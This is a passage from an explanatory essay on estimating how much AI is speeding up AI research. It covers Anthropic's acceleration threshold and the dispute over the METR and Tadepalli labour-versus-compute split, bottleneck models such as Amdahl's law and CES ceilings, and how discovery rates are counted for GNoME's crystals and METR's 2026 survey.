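The last row agrees with Tadepalli's own calculation that an 80 to 20 split requires the cost to rise about 2.5 times with each doubling, which Tadepalli treats as a reason to doubt METR's figure. But the second row weakens Tadepalli's claim that AI's share of the whole acceleration is below half, because a rise of only 15% brings it up to half. The claim therefore depends on compute having an almost constant price, which Tadepalli admits is probably false. Tadepalli's broader point, that METR's 80% may include a good deal of compute, holds even if the cost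 rises much more steeply. It is stronger still if labour and compute are poorer substitutes than the formula assumes, because AI's part of the split then stays below 75% even if the cost rises fourfold with each doubling.

Another assumption is that Anthropic adjusted quickly. Chip contracts take time, and teams may resist giving up their share. For delay alone to bring the split to 80 to 20, Anthropic would need to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" if leading companies were that slow about a decision they reconsider constantly. A smaller delay is easier to believe, and AI's share would still rise above half if Anthropic made less than about three-quarters of the adjustment, measured on the formula's logarithmic scale.

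Total spending figures don't show how much Anthropic increased its experiment compute. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. But Tadepalli's argument requires more than rapid growth. If experiment compute had always grown fourfold a year, that growth would already be part of the normal pace, so only a rise above the earlier path could cause an acceleration. Raising experiment compute to 2.5 times that path would be equivalent to bringing forward eight months of growth, which is feasible but expensive for a company that can shift chips between uses.

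The split also depends on the exponents. With full adjustment and a constant price, AI's part of the split equals the exponent for labour, so Greenblatt's plausible range of 0.3 to 0.7 gives AI between 24% and 56% of the whole acceleration. An exponent near 0.9 would support METR's view, but Tadepalli considers it implausible. In this kind of formula, a company that spends well divides its budget in proportion to the exponents, and Epoch's estimates suggest that AI companies spend less on research staff than on research compute. That points to an exponent for labour below 0.55, and so to a smaller share for AI. This inference assumes that companies spend well, but Tadepalli already relies on that assumption.

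On experiment compute, METR said only that it expected no significant shortage over the next twelve months. Lorica reports that, more generally, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in that time. Tadepalli accepts this, but adds that there may be no shortage because Anthropic can keep increasing its supply. In that case, the absence of a bottleneck would be evidence that compute is contributing to Anthropic's progress.

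Monthly figures for the compute Anthropic used on experiments, compared with its earlier trend, would do the most to settle the dispute. Anthropic has begun to publish how it allocates compute, and a monthly series that separated experiments from final training runs would allow a direct test. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through the project. Knowing that division would not have answered Tadepalli's question, although the records behind it might have helped.

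### Compute bought because of AI

Tadepalli's charitable reading of METR's 80% is that METR may have counted the effect of extra experiment compute as AI's effect, because the compute became worth buying only once AI had made researchers faster. If so, the two could agree about everything that happened at Anthropic and still report different percentages.

Suppose AI makes researchers four times as fast, and the company responds by quadrupling the compute for experiments. Research then runs at four times its normal pace, a gain of 3. How much of that gain is due to AI?

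| Way of counting | AI's share of the gain |
|---|---|
| Add AI first, then the compute | 38% |
| Split the gain on a logarithmic scale | 55% |
| Add the compute first, then AI | 71% |
| Remove AI, and with it the compute the company bought in response | 100% |

With AI and no extra compute, research would go 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55), so AI accounts for 1.1 of the total increase of 3. With the extra compute and no AI, it would go 1.9 times as fast (4^0.45), so adding AI afterwards accounts for 2.1 of the 3. Neither order is more correct, because each input makes the other more valuable. The logarithmic split doesn't depend on the order, but it is also a convention.

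The right way to count depends on the question. If the question is what would have happened had Anthropic's researchers never had AI, the count should exclude the compute they would not have needed, so METR's figure is the natural one. A government considering a limit on research compute wants to know what AI could do without the extra chips. If AI has made researchers 2.5 times as fast, keeping experiment compute on its old path would reduce the pace of research from 2.5 times normal to about 1.7 times. This is why Tadepalli's post favours rules that restrict research compute.

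It is also hard to decide where to stop when counting the compute that AI leads a company to buy. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, and notes that more revenue means more money for compute. Better AI therefore also helps fund larger training runs by raising revenue. If everything Anthropic bought with income from its models counted as an effect of AI, that would include nearly all of the company's chips and leave almost nothing to compare them with.

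Reporting the increase in researchers' speed and the increase in experiment compute separately is more informative, because anyone can then combine them to suit their question. Neither number is public for Anthropic in 2026.

### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration depends on the cause of a speed-up as well as its size, so it matters in practice how much of the speed-up came from AI and how much from compute.

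In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its progress by a large amount, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that a true figure above two seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

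In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic then stated in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who did not take part in METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence, concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already met it.

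Tadepalli's objection barely weakens this conclusion. Anthropic's policy requires only that automated research is plausibly responsible in large part, and a share of 44% arguably meets that standard. The measured pace gives better support for "not yet". METR's estimate of 1.9 is below two, although its confidence interval extends well above two. METR also compared recent progress with an average, while the policy requires a comparison with Anthropic's fastest sustained pace before AI gave significant help. On Epoch's public scores, Claude gained 15.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a period that covers the required three generations if they are counted by name. The pace from September 2025 to June 2026 was less than 1.5 times that. Anthropic could argue in its own favor that this was the faster baseline, and Cotra could answer that it was never a sustained pace because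 it includes the one-off jump to reasoning models.

Cotra has a better argument from the policy's wording than from the 1.9. A model can cross the threshold if Anthropic expects the pace to double, even if the company has not yet observed a doubling. METR's estimate is close to two, and METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year. Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, so it must have thought a doubling was at least a serious possibility in the near future. If it thought a doubling was likely, the condition on pace was already satisfied.

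## Whether a research multiplier can rise without limit

Even if Anthropic's pace has doubled, a multiplier of 2 is far below the 250 and 2,000 that Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast. People who call research multipliers unbounded may mean that the scale has no top number, that research can keep getting faster, or that research could keep making progress forever.

A research multiplier is a ratio, so its scale has no highest number. The same is true of a train's speed in kilometres per hour, so this doesn't show that research can speed up without limit.

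Whether research can keep getting faster depends on how much it needs things that AI can't speed up. Whether progress can continue forever is a separate question, which depends on how much room for improvement is left. A company could get stuck at ten times the normal pace and still improve its models forever, or keep accelerating and run out of improvements within months.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to scientific progress:

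speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Here f is the share of the work that gets faster, and S is how many times faster it gets. If AI makes 90% of research ten times faster, research as a whole goes 5.3 times faster. If it makes that 90% a hundred times faster, the overall speedup is 9.2 times. Even if the 90% took no time at all, research would go only 10 times faster, because the other 10% would take as long as before. In general, the limit is 1/(1 − f).

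A research multiplier can therefore be very high only if almost none of the work stays at its old speed. The table shows, for each multiplier, how much of a 40-hour week's work could stay at that speed if everything else became instantaneous.

| Multiplier | Share of work that must become instantaneous | Work that can stay at its old speed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 8 hours |
| 25 | 96% | 1.6 hours |
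| 250 | 99.6% | 10 minutes |
| 2,000 | 99.95% | 1.2 minutes |

Amdahl's law assumes that research always needs the same mix of work, which means an elasticity of substitution of zero. If more of the fast work can partly make up for less of the slow work, the ceiling is higher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives a ceiling for any elasticity below 1:

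ceiling = (1/h)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here h is the share of research tasks that only people can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If h is 10%, the ceiling on the research multiplier is 10 when σ is 0, as in Amdahl's law. It is 100 when σ is 0.5, and about 370 at Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61.

The share h also shrinks as AI improves. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. One doubling would then reduce h from 10% to 4% and raise the ceiling from 10 to 25 under Amdahl's law, or from 370 to about 3,800 at an elasticity of 0.61. This estimate assumes that METR's tasks are typical of AI research, which is generous because they have clear instructions and checkable answers. Still, Amdahl's law sets a ceiling only for a given level of automation.

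### The dispute over AI 2027

The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* used this rule to criticise Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast. It called AI 2027 the best-researched argument for short timelines, but questioned whether research could speed up so much. In the comments, its author gave an example in which AI research consists of 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. Suppose AI is vastly better than people at 150 of them and somewhat better at 40, but helps little with the last ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times faster.

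One commenter replied that a "superhuman AI researcher" can't have such gaps, because the definition requires it to do the best researcher's whole job 30 times faster. Even if it were only as good as people at the ten slow activities, it would do them at 30 times human speed, which raises the ceiling from 100 to 3,000. In the same comments, one of the people behind AI 2027 agreed and added that they had already accounted for bottlenecks in their analysis, though they were very uncertain about it.

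The critic replied that speed helps little with work that AI does badly. Many fast AI researchers may not be worth much if they choose poor experiments, so people might still have to choose the experiments. In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, the critic admitted misunderstanding the term "superhuman AI researcher". The critic still found the very high speed-ups hard to accept, but allowed that this could be a failure of intuition.

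The reply is right about the definition. Once AI can do every part of the job, no human step is left to slow it down, so the critic's doubt is about how soon such a system will exist. But the reply deals only with labour. At a multiplier of 250, a company makes a year's algorithmic progress in about a day and a half, while a large training run can take three months or more, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Companies can partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, but nobody knows how much progress that allows.

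### Ceilings from fixed compute

Experiment compute can limit research even if AI does all the labour. Suppose labour and compute start with equal shares in a CES production function, and AI then supplies unlimited labour while compute stays fixed. If the elasticity is below 1, the labour term in the formula shrinks to nothing, which leaves

ceiling = (1/γ)^(σ/(1 − σ))

where γ is compute's share and σ is now the elasticity between labour and compute. With γ at one half, the ceiling is 2 when σ is 0.5 and 16 when σ is 0.8. At an elasticity of 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, there is no ceiling, and with equal shares the speed of research is the square root of the amount of labour.

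| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | A million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |

With ten times the labour, elasticities of 0.8, 0.9 and 1 give similar speed-ups, from 2.7 to 3.2 times. No existing estimate of AI's effect on research is precise enough to tell these apart. Yet an elasticity of 0.8 limits research to 16 times its normal speed, however much labour is added, while an elasticity of 1 sets no limit. The speed-ups that companies see today therefore can't show whether or where research speed will level off. This is a good reason for Greenblatt to trust a Cobb-Douglas formula only for increases of less than about 30-fold.

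### Whether compute is a bottleneck

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure this elasticity using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies respond to a 1% fall in the relative price of compute by using σ% more of it per employee, the elasticity is σ.

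This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means labour can readily replace compute and there is no ceiling. But companies may need experiments close to the size of their largest models, because small tests may not show what works at full scale. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis with the number of near-frontier experiments in place of raw compute. Models grew so quickly that the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of computation got cheaper. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra labour without extra experiments doesn't speed up research.

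The data are too weak to decide between the two results. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experiment compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it implies that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed. One of their checks also weakens the first estimate. When they calculated the price of compute differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is only about one standard error below 1.

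Making AI software more efficient would not remove this bottleneck, since it reduces the compute needed for experiments and full training runs by the same proportion. A company could still run only as many near-frontier experiments as before. Researchers can already predict large-scale results from small tests to some extent, and getting better at this would help.

Other evidence suggests that better methods depend on growing compute. An earlier study estimated that improved methods made language models about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without particular improvements. Together, the improvements they tested made training less than 10 times more efficient. They estimate that others described in the literature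 add less than another factor of 10, so the total gain for small models was less than 100-fold.

Most of the rest seems to come from methods that help more at larger scales. The main one is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. By extrapolating this trend, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023. The transformer and a better balance between model size and training data made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. This is a long extrapolation, because their largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

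This result also complicates the measurement of algorithmic progress. Suppose a company invents nothing and trains larger transformers each year. Its methods would appear to improve every year when compared with an LSTM of the same size, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but they would show no improvement when compared with an earlier transformer. A multiplier based on the LSTM comparison would therefore count gains from buying more chips as gains from research.

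If past gains depended on growing compute, then research with a fixed stock of chips may slow down sooner than the historical record suggests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for this dependence. Companies expected to keep buying chips, so they may have found methods that suit large scales and had little reason to look for others. With fixed compute, they might look for different methods and find them.

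### Why ideas get harder to find

Research can also slow down because each discovery leaves fewer easy ones. The economist Charles Jones included this effect in a 1995 model of growth:

improvement per year = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Applied to AI, A is the efficiency of the methods and L is research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) is how much extra labour helps. It is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives the proportional growth rate:

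growth rate = L^λ / A^β

If both exponents are 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate unless the company doubles its research staff. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that steady growth in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has similarly required more and more research effort.

AI could overcome this effect by increasing the labour as well as improving the technology. If AI does all the research, more efficient methods let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. In the simplest version, L grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress then speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

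Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and progress accelerates only if the ratio is above 1. Tadepalli lists published estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 4, and its argument that feedback could overcome diminishing returns depends on figures like these.

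Most of the uncertainty ranges extend below 1. The estimates may also be too high, because they come from years when compute was growing quickly. If some of the improvement depended on larger models, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the returns would be lower with fixed compute. On the other hand, most of the estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training run.

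### The 15% condition

A self-sustaining acceleration, as Cunningham and colleagues define it, is one that AI can drive without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They find that it requires the product of three quantities to be above 1:

returns to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability from better methods > 1

They put the returns to research at about 1, because the efficiency of methods and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and take the third quantity as 6.5, so each point requires roughly 15% more effective compute (1 / 6.5). With returns of 1, getting that 15% from better methods takes about 15% more research effort. A model that scores one point higher must therefore make research at least 15% more productive to supply the extra effort the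 next point requires.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point increase in a model's score has recently raised engineers' productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If Anthropic's survey figure of a fourfold gain is right, productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, or rose about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger.

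The 9% is probably too high as an average, because the survey may overstate the gain and research also depends on compute. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, a fourfold uplift would come to only about 5% per point.

But a recent rise can be missed in an average over 16 points. Kwa's central estimate of uplift at Anthropic was 2.5 for spring 2026, and Cotra's was 10 for that autumn. Claude models have recently gained about ten points every six months on Epoch's public scores. A fourfold rise over ten points is about 15% a point, or 8% with Greenblatt's exponent. The 15% figure is at the threshold. Kwa and Cotra used such different methods that much of this rise may not be real.

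The threshold is just as uncertain. The highest estimate of efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues list is tenfold a year. If that is right and research inputs only triple each year, the returns to research are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9%. However, research inputs may now be growing faster too, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

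Even if AI met the condition, the acceleration might be brief. AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model training than others, and some parts have little room to improve. If software uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, AI can at most double its efficiency. Progress would speed up while such gains lasted, then slow unless AI also began to improve the parts holding it back.

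### A tenfold pace after full automation

The 9% figure from Cunningham and colleagues is for AI that assists human researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate how progress would change once AI did all the research. They start from the Jones model, average the results for three areas of AI research, and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 31% (2^0.39 ≈ 1.31), and the next doubling takes 76% as long.

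If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as they estimate it does now, the first nine doublings take about 17 months:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17

The growth rate is then more than ten times what it was. A year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

This projection assumes that AI has fully automated the research, that the returns to research stay constant, and that compute, data and slow steps such as training runs don't limit progress. If the returns were 0.83, as in computer chess, progress would slow after automation instead of accelerating. Chan, Winter and colleagues regard the evidence on compute as mixed, but they think data could be a serious limit in fields such as biology, where AI can't quickly check whether an idea works.

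The projection is conservative in one way because it leaves out any immediate jump in speed when AI takes over the research. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that a leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people it employs now. Their estimate assumes that models this capable would cost no more to run than today's.

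The value of 1.40 for λ is less cautious, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they didn't duplicate one another's work at all. Tadepalli rules out values above 1, as do Whitfill and Wu. With a λ of 1 and the same returns to research, progress would take about two years to reach a tenfold pace.

Any fixed value of λ also implies that adding researchers always helps. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this can't be right. No number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to design, install and test each change before starting on the next. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the factory, would let more of them work at once.

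The outcome then depends on how quickly these tools improve. If they keep up with the number of AI researchers, progress can accelerate as in the usual models. If they improve more slowly than the number of researchers grows, but faster than the technology itself, progress also accelerates, but later. If they improve only fast enough to support steady growth, automation may make research faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. Hardly anyone has studied which case is correct. Trammell suggests giving the same research problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents to see when extra agents stop helping.

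Tadepalli's model does not assume full automation, but it does require AI to improve quickly enough in two ways. AI must take over more of the tasks that only people can do now, and it must do its own tasks with less compute, so that the same chips can run more AI researchers. The returns to each kind of improvement must be above 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for using less compute.

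Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the data are too poor to support one. Growth in efficiency affects the result most. When it was in the slowest fifth of the simulated values, progress never accelerated permanently, and when it was in the fastest fifth, progress did so in 85% of simulations. Tadepalli's model doesn't include the compute needed for experiments, so a shortage of chips could prevent acceleration even where the model allows it.

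### How much more efficient AI software can get

None of these models limits how efficient software can become, but a pocket calculator will never be able to run the equivalent of a top scientist. Chan, Winter and colleagues accept that the returns to research must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits.

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated in 2025 how far away those limits might be. They put the computation a human brain uses to learn over 30 years at about 10^24 operations, and assumed that training the first AI able to automate all AI research would take about 10^28, making it 10,000 times less efficient at learning than a person. Allowing for uncertainty, they put this gap at 2 to 6 factors of ten. Software could also learn more efficiently than the brain, which has physical constraints and learns from imperfect material. They guessed that this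 could add another 4 to 10 factors of ten, for a total of 6 to 16.

These figures are largely guesswork, and the upper end is far beyond anything on record. Davidson and Houlden knew of no gain in training efficiency much larger than the hundredfold improvement for GPT-2-level models over about three years. Even the most optimistic figure is finite, and a high multiplier would reach that limit quickly. They assumed that effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, with half of that growth, on a logarithmic scale, coming from software. At that pace, software alone raises effective compute tenfold every two years. The table shows how long the remaining improvements would last at higher speeds.

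| Multiplier on algorithmic progress | 6 factors of ten left | 11 left | 16 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 years | 22 years | 32 years |
| 10 | 1.2 years | 2.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 250 | 18 days | 32 days | 47 days |
| 2,000 | 2 days | 4 days | 6 days |

Progress would probably slow down well before reaching the limit. Davidson and Houlden assumed that the returns to research fall steadily with each doubling of efficiency and reach zero at the limit. Their median estimate of the returns at the start is 1.2, so the returns would fall to 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and progress would stop accelerating. With the limit 11 factors of ten away, software would then be about 70 times more efficient than at the start. They say the returns could fall much sooner or much later.

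Davidson and Houlden still expected a large acceleration. They gave about a 60% chance that, after full automation, software improvements alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year, measured at the recent pace, and about a 20% chance that they would produce more than ten. These accelerations are much smaller than a multiplier of 2,000, partly because they are averages over a whole year.

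Companies could keep improving AI after software reached its limit by buying more and better chips, but they would have to wait for factories to make them. Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier might still be high at that point, because it doesn't account for new ideas becoming harder to find. A company could therefore have a multiplier of 2,000 even with almost nothing left to improve.

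## Rates of scientific discovery

Discovery rates count what research finds, such as theorems proved, compounds made or drugs approved in a year, whereas a research multiplier measures only how fast research goes. People can also use discovery rates outside AI companies, in mathematics, chemistry and medicine. But the rate depends heavily on how people define a single discovery.

### Units of discovery

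Papers are the easiest unit to count. In August 2026, METR published a survey of discovery rates that included totals from arXiv, a free online archive where mathematicians post new papers. In combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, authors submitted an average of 368 papers a month in 2025, 377 in January 2026 and 743 in July 2026. The increase doesn't show that mathematicians were learning twice as much about combinatorics, because AI makes papers quicker to write and a count gives a minor result the same weight as a major one.

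A count of solutions to a fixed list of problems is harder to inflate, because someone chose the problems before anyone knew which ones AI could solve. The mathematician Ben Green has circulated a list of 100 open problems since 2018. By METR's count, mathematicians solved 13 of them from 2019 to 2025, or just under two a year. From Green's last revision in December 2025 to mid-August 2026, they solved two more and half of another, and AI contributed to one of the full solutions and to the partial one. If the partial solution counts as a whole, the 2019–2025 rate would produce three or more solutions in that much time about one time in nine by chance, so the result is only weak evidence of acceleration.

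A discovery rate based on a list of problems has a maximum score, because solvers can't solve more than 100 problems from a list of 100. They also usually take the easier problems first, so the rate may fall even if they are improving.

Discoveries are also hard to date. The longest list in METR's survey is of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The website that tracks them records when it changed a problem's status, which may be decades after someone solved it. METR instead used the year of the paper that the site cites for each solution. By that measure, the rate of solutions rose in 2024, for reasons METR can't explain, and again in 2026, when many of the solutions came from AI. AI also lets more people attempt these problems. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes how Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics,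 solved an Erdős problem using a ChatGPT subscription.

Some results improve a number without settling a question. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, states that all the points where a certain function equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the share of points proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, this brought a proof of the hypothesis no closer. Even a share of 100% would not prove it, because a few exceptions among infinitely many points make up 0% of the total.

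Equal improvements in a bound can also differ greatly in difficulty. Computer scientists use an exponent to describe how many steps it takes to multiply large matrices (tables of numbers), and a lower exponent means fewer steps. They cut the best proven exponent from 2.8074 to 2.3755 between 1969 and 1990. The six improvements after 2010 lowered it by 0.0024 in total. Each of those six may have been as hard to find as the earlier ones, but a measure based on size would give them almost no weight.

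Years of work saved is the most ambitious unit, because it could put crystals, theorems and drugs on a single scale:

years saved = number of discoveries / number per year with older methods

Like a research multiplier, it depends on the baseline. It also depends on counting the same kind of thing above and below the line.

### DeepMind's 800 years of crystals

Merchant and Cubuk (2023) made the most famous use of this unit in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*. They announced that GNoME, an AI system built at Google DeepMind, had discovered 2.2 million new crystals, equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. GNoME proposes crystal structures and predicts which will be stable. A standard method based on quantum mechanics then calculates their energies, and the results are added to GNoME's training data.

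The figure of 800 follows from two numbers. Over the previous decade, other computational methods had helped discover 28,000 materials, or 2,800 a year:

2,200,000 / 2,800 ≈ 786 years

However, the 2.2 million crystals and the 28,000 in the baseline were counted differently. A crystal is stable if it would not break down into other compounds with lower energy. All 2.2 million passed this test against the compounds known before GNoME, but only 380,000 passed when Merchant and Cubuk also compared the new crystals with each other. The baseline is the rise in the number of known stable crystals from 20,000 to 48,000, so the 380,000 are the fairer comparison. At the baseline rate, finding that many would take 136 years.

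The baseline also assumes that researchers without GNoME would have kept discovering 2,800 materials a year for centuries. If their output had instead doubled every decade, they would have reached 380,000 in about 30 years and 2.2 million in about 53.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) found little evidence that any of the crystals were all three of new, useful and possible to make in a laboratory. More than 18,000 of the crystals contained promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that exist only in minute quantities. About 23,500 more contained other highly radioactive elements, such as plutonium.

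Disorder is a more serious problem. Atoms of the metals terbium and samarium, for example, have nearly the same size and charge, so in a real crystal they would usually mix at random in the same positions. GNoME's energy calculations are for absolute zero, where nothing favours mixing, so they give each metal its own positions. The database then lists an orderly new crystal where a chemist would expect a disordered version of a known one. Artificial ordering also makes crystals less symmetrical. The four most common symmetry types in the database all lack a centre of symmetry and together cover about 34% of the entries. Only one such type is among the 24 most common in the main database of known inorganic crystals, and it covers about 1%.

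Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten entries at random and found a known structure that matched each one, usually with higher symmetry. Even if a quarter of the entries had new structures, a sample this small would include none of them about one time in 18. Cheetham and Seshadri expected some of the database to be truly new and thought the basic approach was sound. But they argued that the database contained "proposed compounds", which become materials only when someone shows that they do something useful.

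| What counts as a discovery | Number | Years at 2,800 a year |
|---|---|---|
| A crystal more stable than the compounds known before | 2.2 million | 786 |
| A crystal still stable when compared with the other new ones | 380,000 | 136 |
| The same, without the radioactive elements that the chemists listed | About 343,000 | 123 |
| A crystal that another laboratory had independently made | 736 | 0.26 |

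The last row understates GNoME's contribution, because most of the 28,000 materials in the baseline were also predictions that may never have been synthesized. Still, the same project can amount to eight centuries of progress or three months, depending on the stage at which a prediction counts as a discovery.

Even after a lab makes a compound, chemists can still disagree about whether it is new. Berkeley Lab's A-Lab uses AI to choose recipes and a robot arm to measure, mix and heat the ingredients. According to Helix (2026), a science magazine at Northwestern University, A-Lab's researchers reported 41 new compounds from its first 17 days of continuous work. Other chemists replied that people had already made some of them, and the two sides then argued about what "novelty" meant.

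### METR's survey of August 2026

METR avoided much of this difficulty by looking for changes in pace within each series instead of comparing discoveries across fields. It chose January 2026 as the date when AI's effects might become visible. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR's staff checked the agents' work but warned that mistakes probably remained.

Reports of software vulnerabilities, flaws attackers can use to break into computers, rose most sharply. OpenSSL is a widely used library for encrypting internet traffic, and cURL is a tool for transferring data.

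| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | 2026 disclosures linked to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 11 times | 18 confirmed, 9 possible |
| cURL | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 8 times | 15 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 2.5 times | 26 |

In general, reports of serious flaws rose less than reports of minor ones. Of the 15 cURL flaws linked to AI, 12 were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21.

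The security company VulnCheck found that the number of flaws attackers are known to have used grew by only 10% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the number of all disclosed flaws grew by 45%. This could mean that most of the extra flaws hardly matter. But attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its disclosure, so the count may still catch up. The count may also be low because owners fixed flaws before anyone attacked, which is when finding them is most useful. The figures aren't yet enough to distinguish these possibilities.

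METR thought mathematics had probably accelerated too, but it had little evidence besides paper counts and the Erdős problems. By August, AI had helped solve only three problems from the other lists METR examined. The best known was the Jacobian conjecture, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude disproved in three or more dimensions by finding a counterexample. Progress on a list of 78 problems in computational geometry had slowed, with 13 solutions by 2010 and only four since.

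Records for faster or better algorithms showed no clear acceleration. The chess program Stockfish is the cleanest example, because a third party plays every new version against the same opponent 20,000 times on the same machine. Since 2013, Stockfish has gained about 50 points a year on Elo, the usual rating system for chess players, and that rate has not increased. Its developers have credited a language model with one change, which made the program 0.6% faster.

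METR also looked at mixed-integer programming, a method for finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many aircraft to send on each route. The company Gurobi compares the speed of each new version of its software with that of the previous version, using the same machine and problems. Its four releases from 2022 to 2025 were 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster, while earlier programs of this kind had roughly doubled in speed each year. The last of these releases came out in 2025, so the figures can't show whether progress accelerated after January 2026.

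AI set records in some contests to train small models quickly. The company Hiverge used AI to cut the record time for training an image classifier by about 23%, from 2.59 seconds to about 2 seconds. In a similar contest for a small language model, AI made five contributions, which accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. Neither gain was large compared with those from earlier human records.

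### Why vulnerabilities sped up and chess did not

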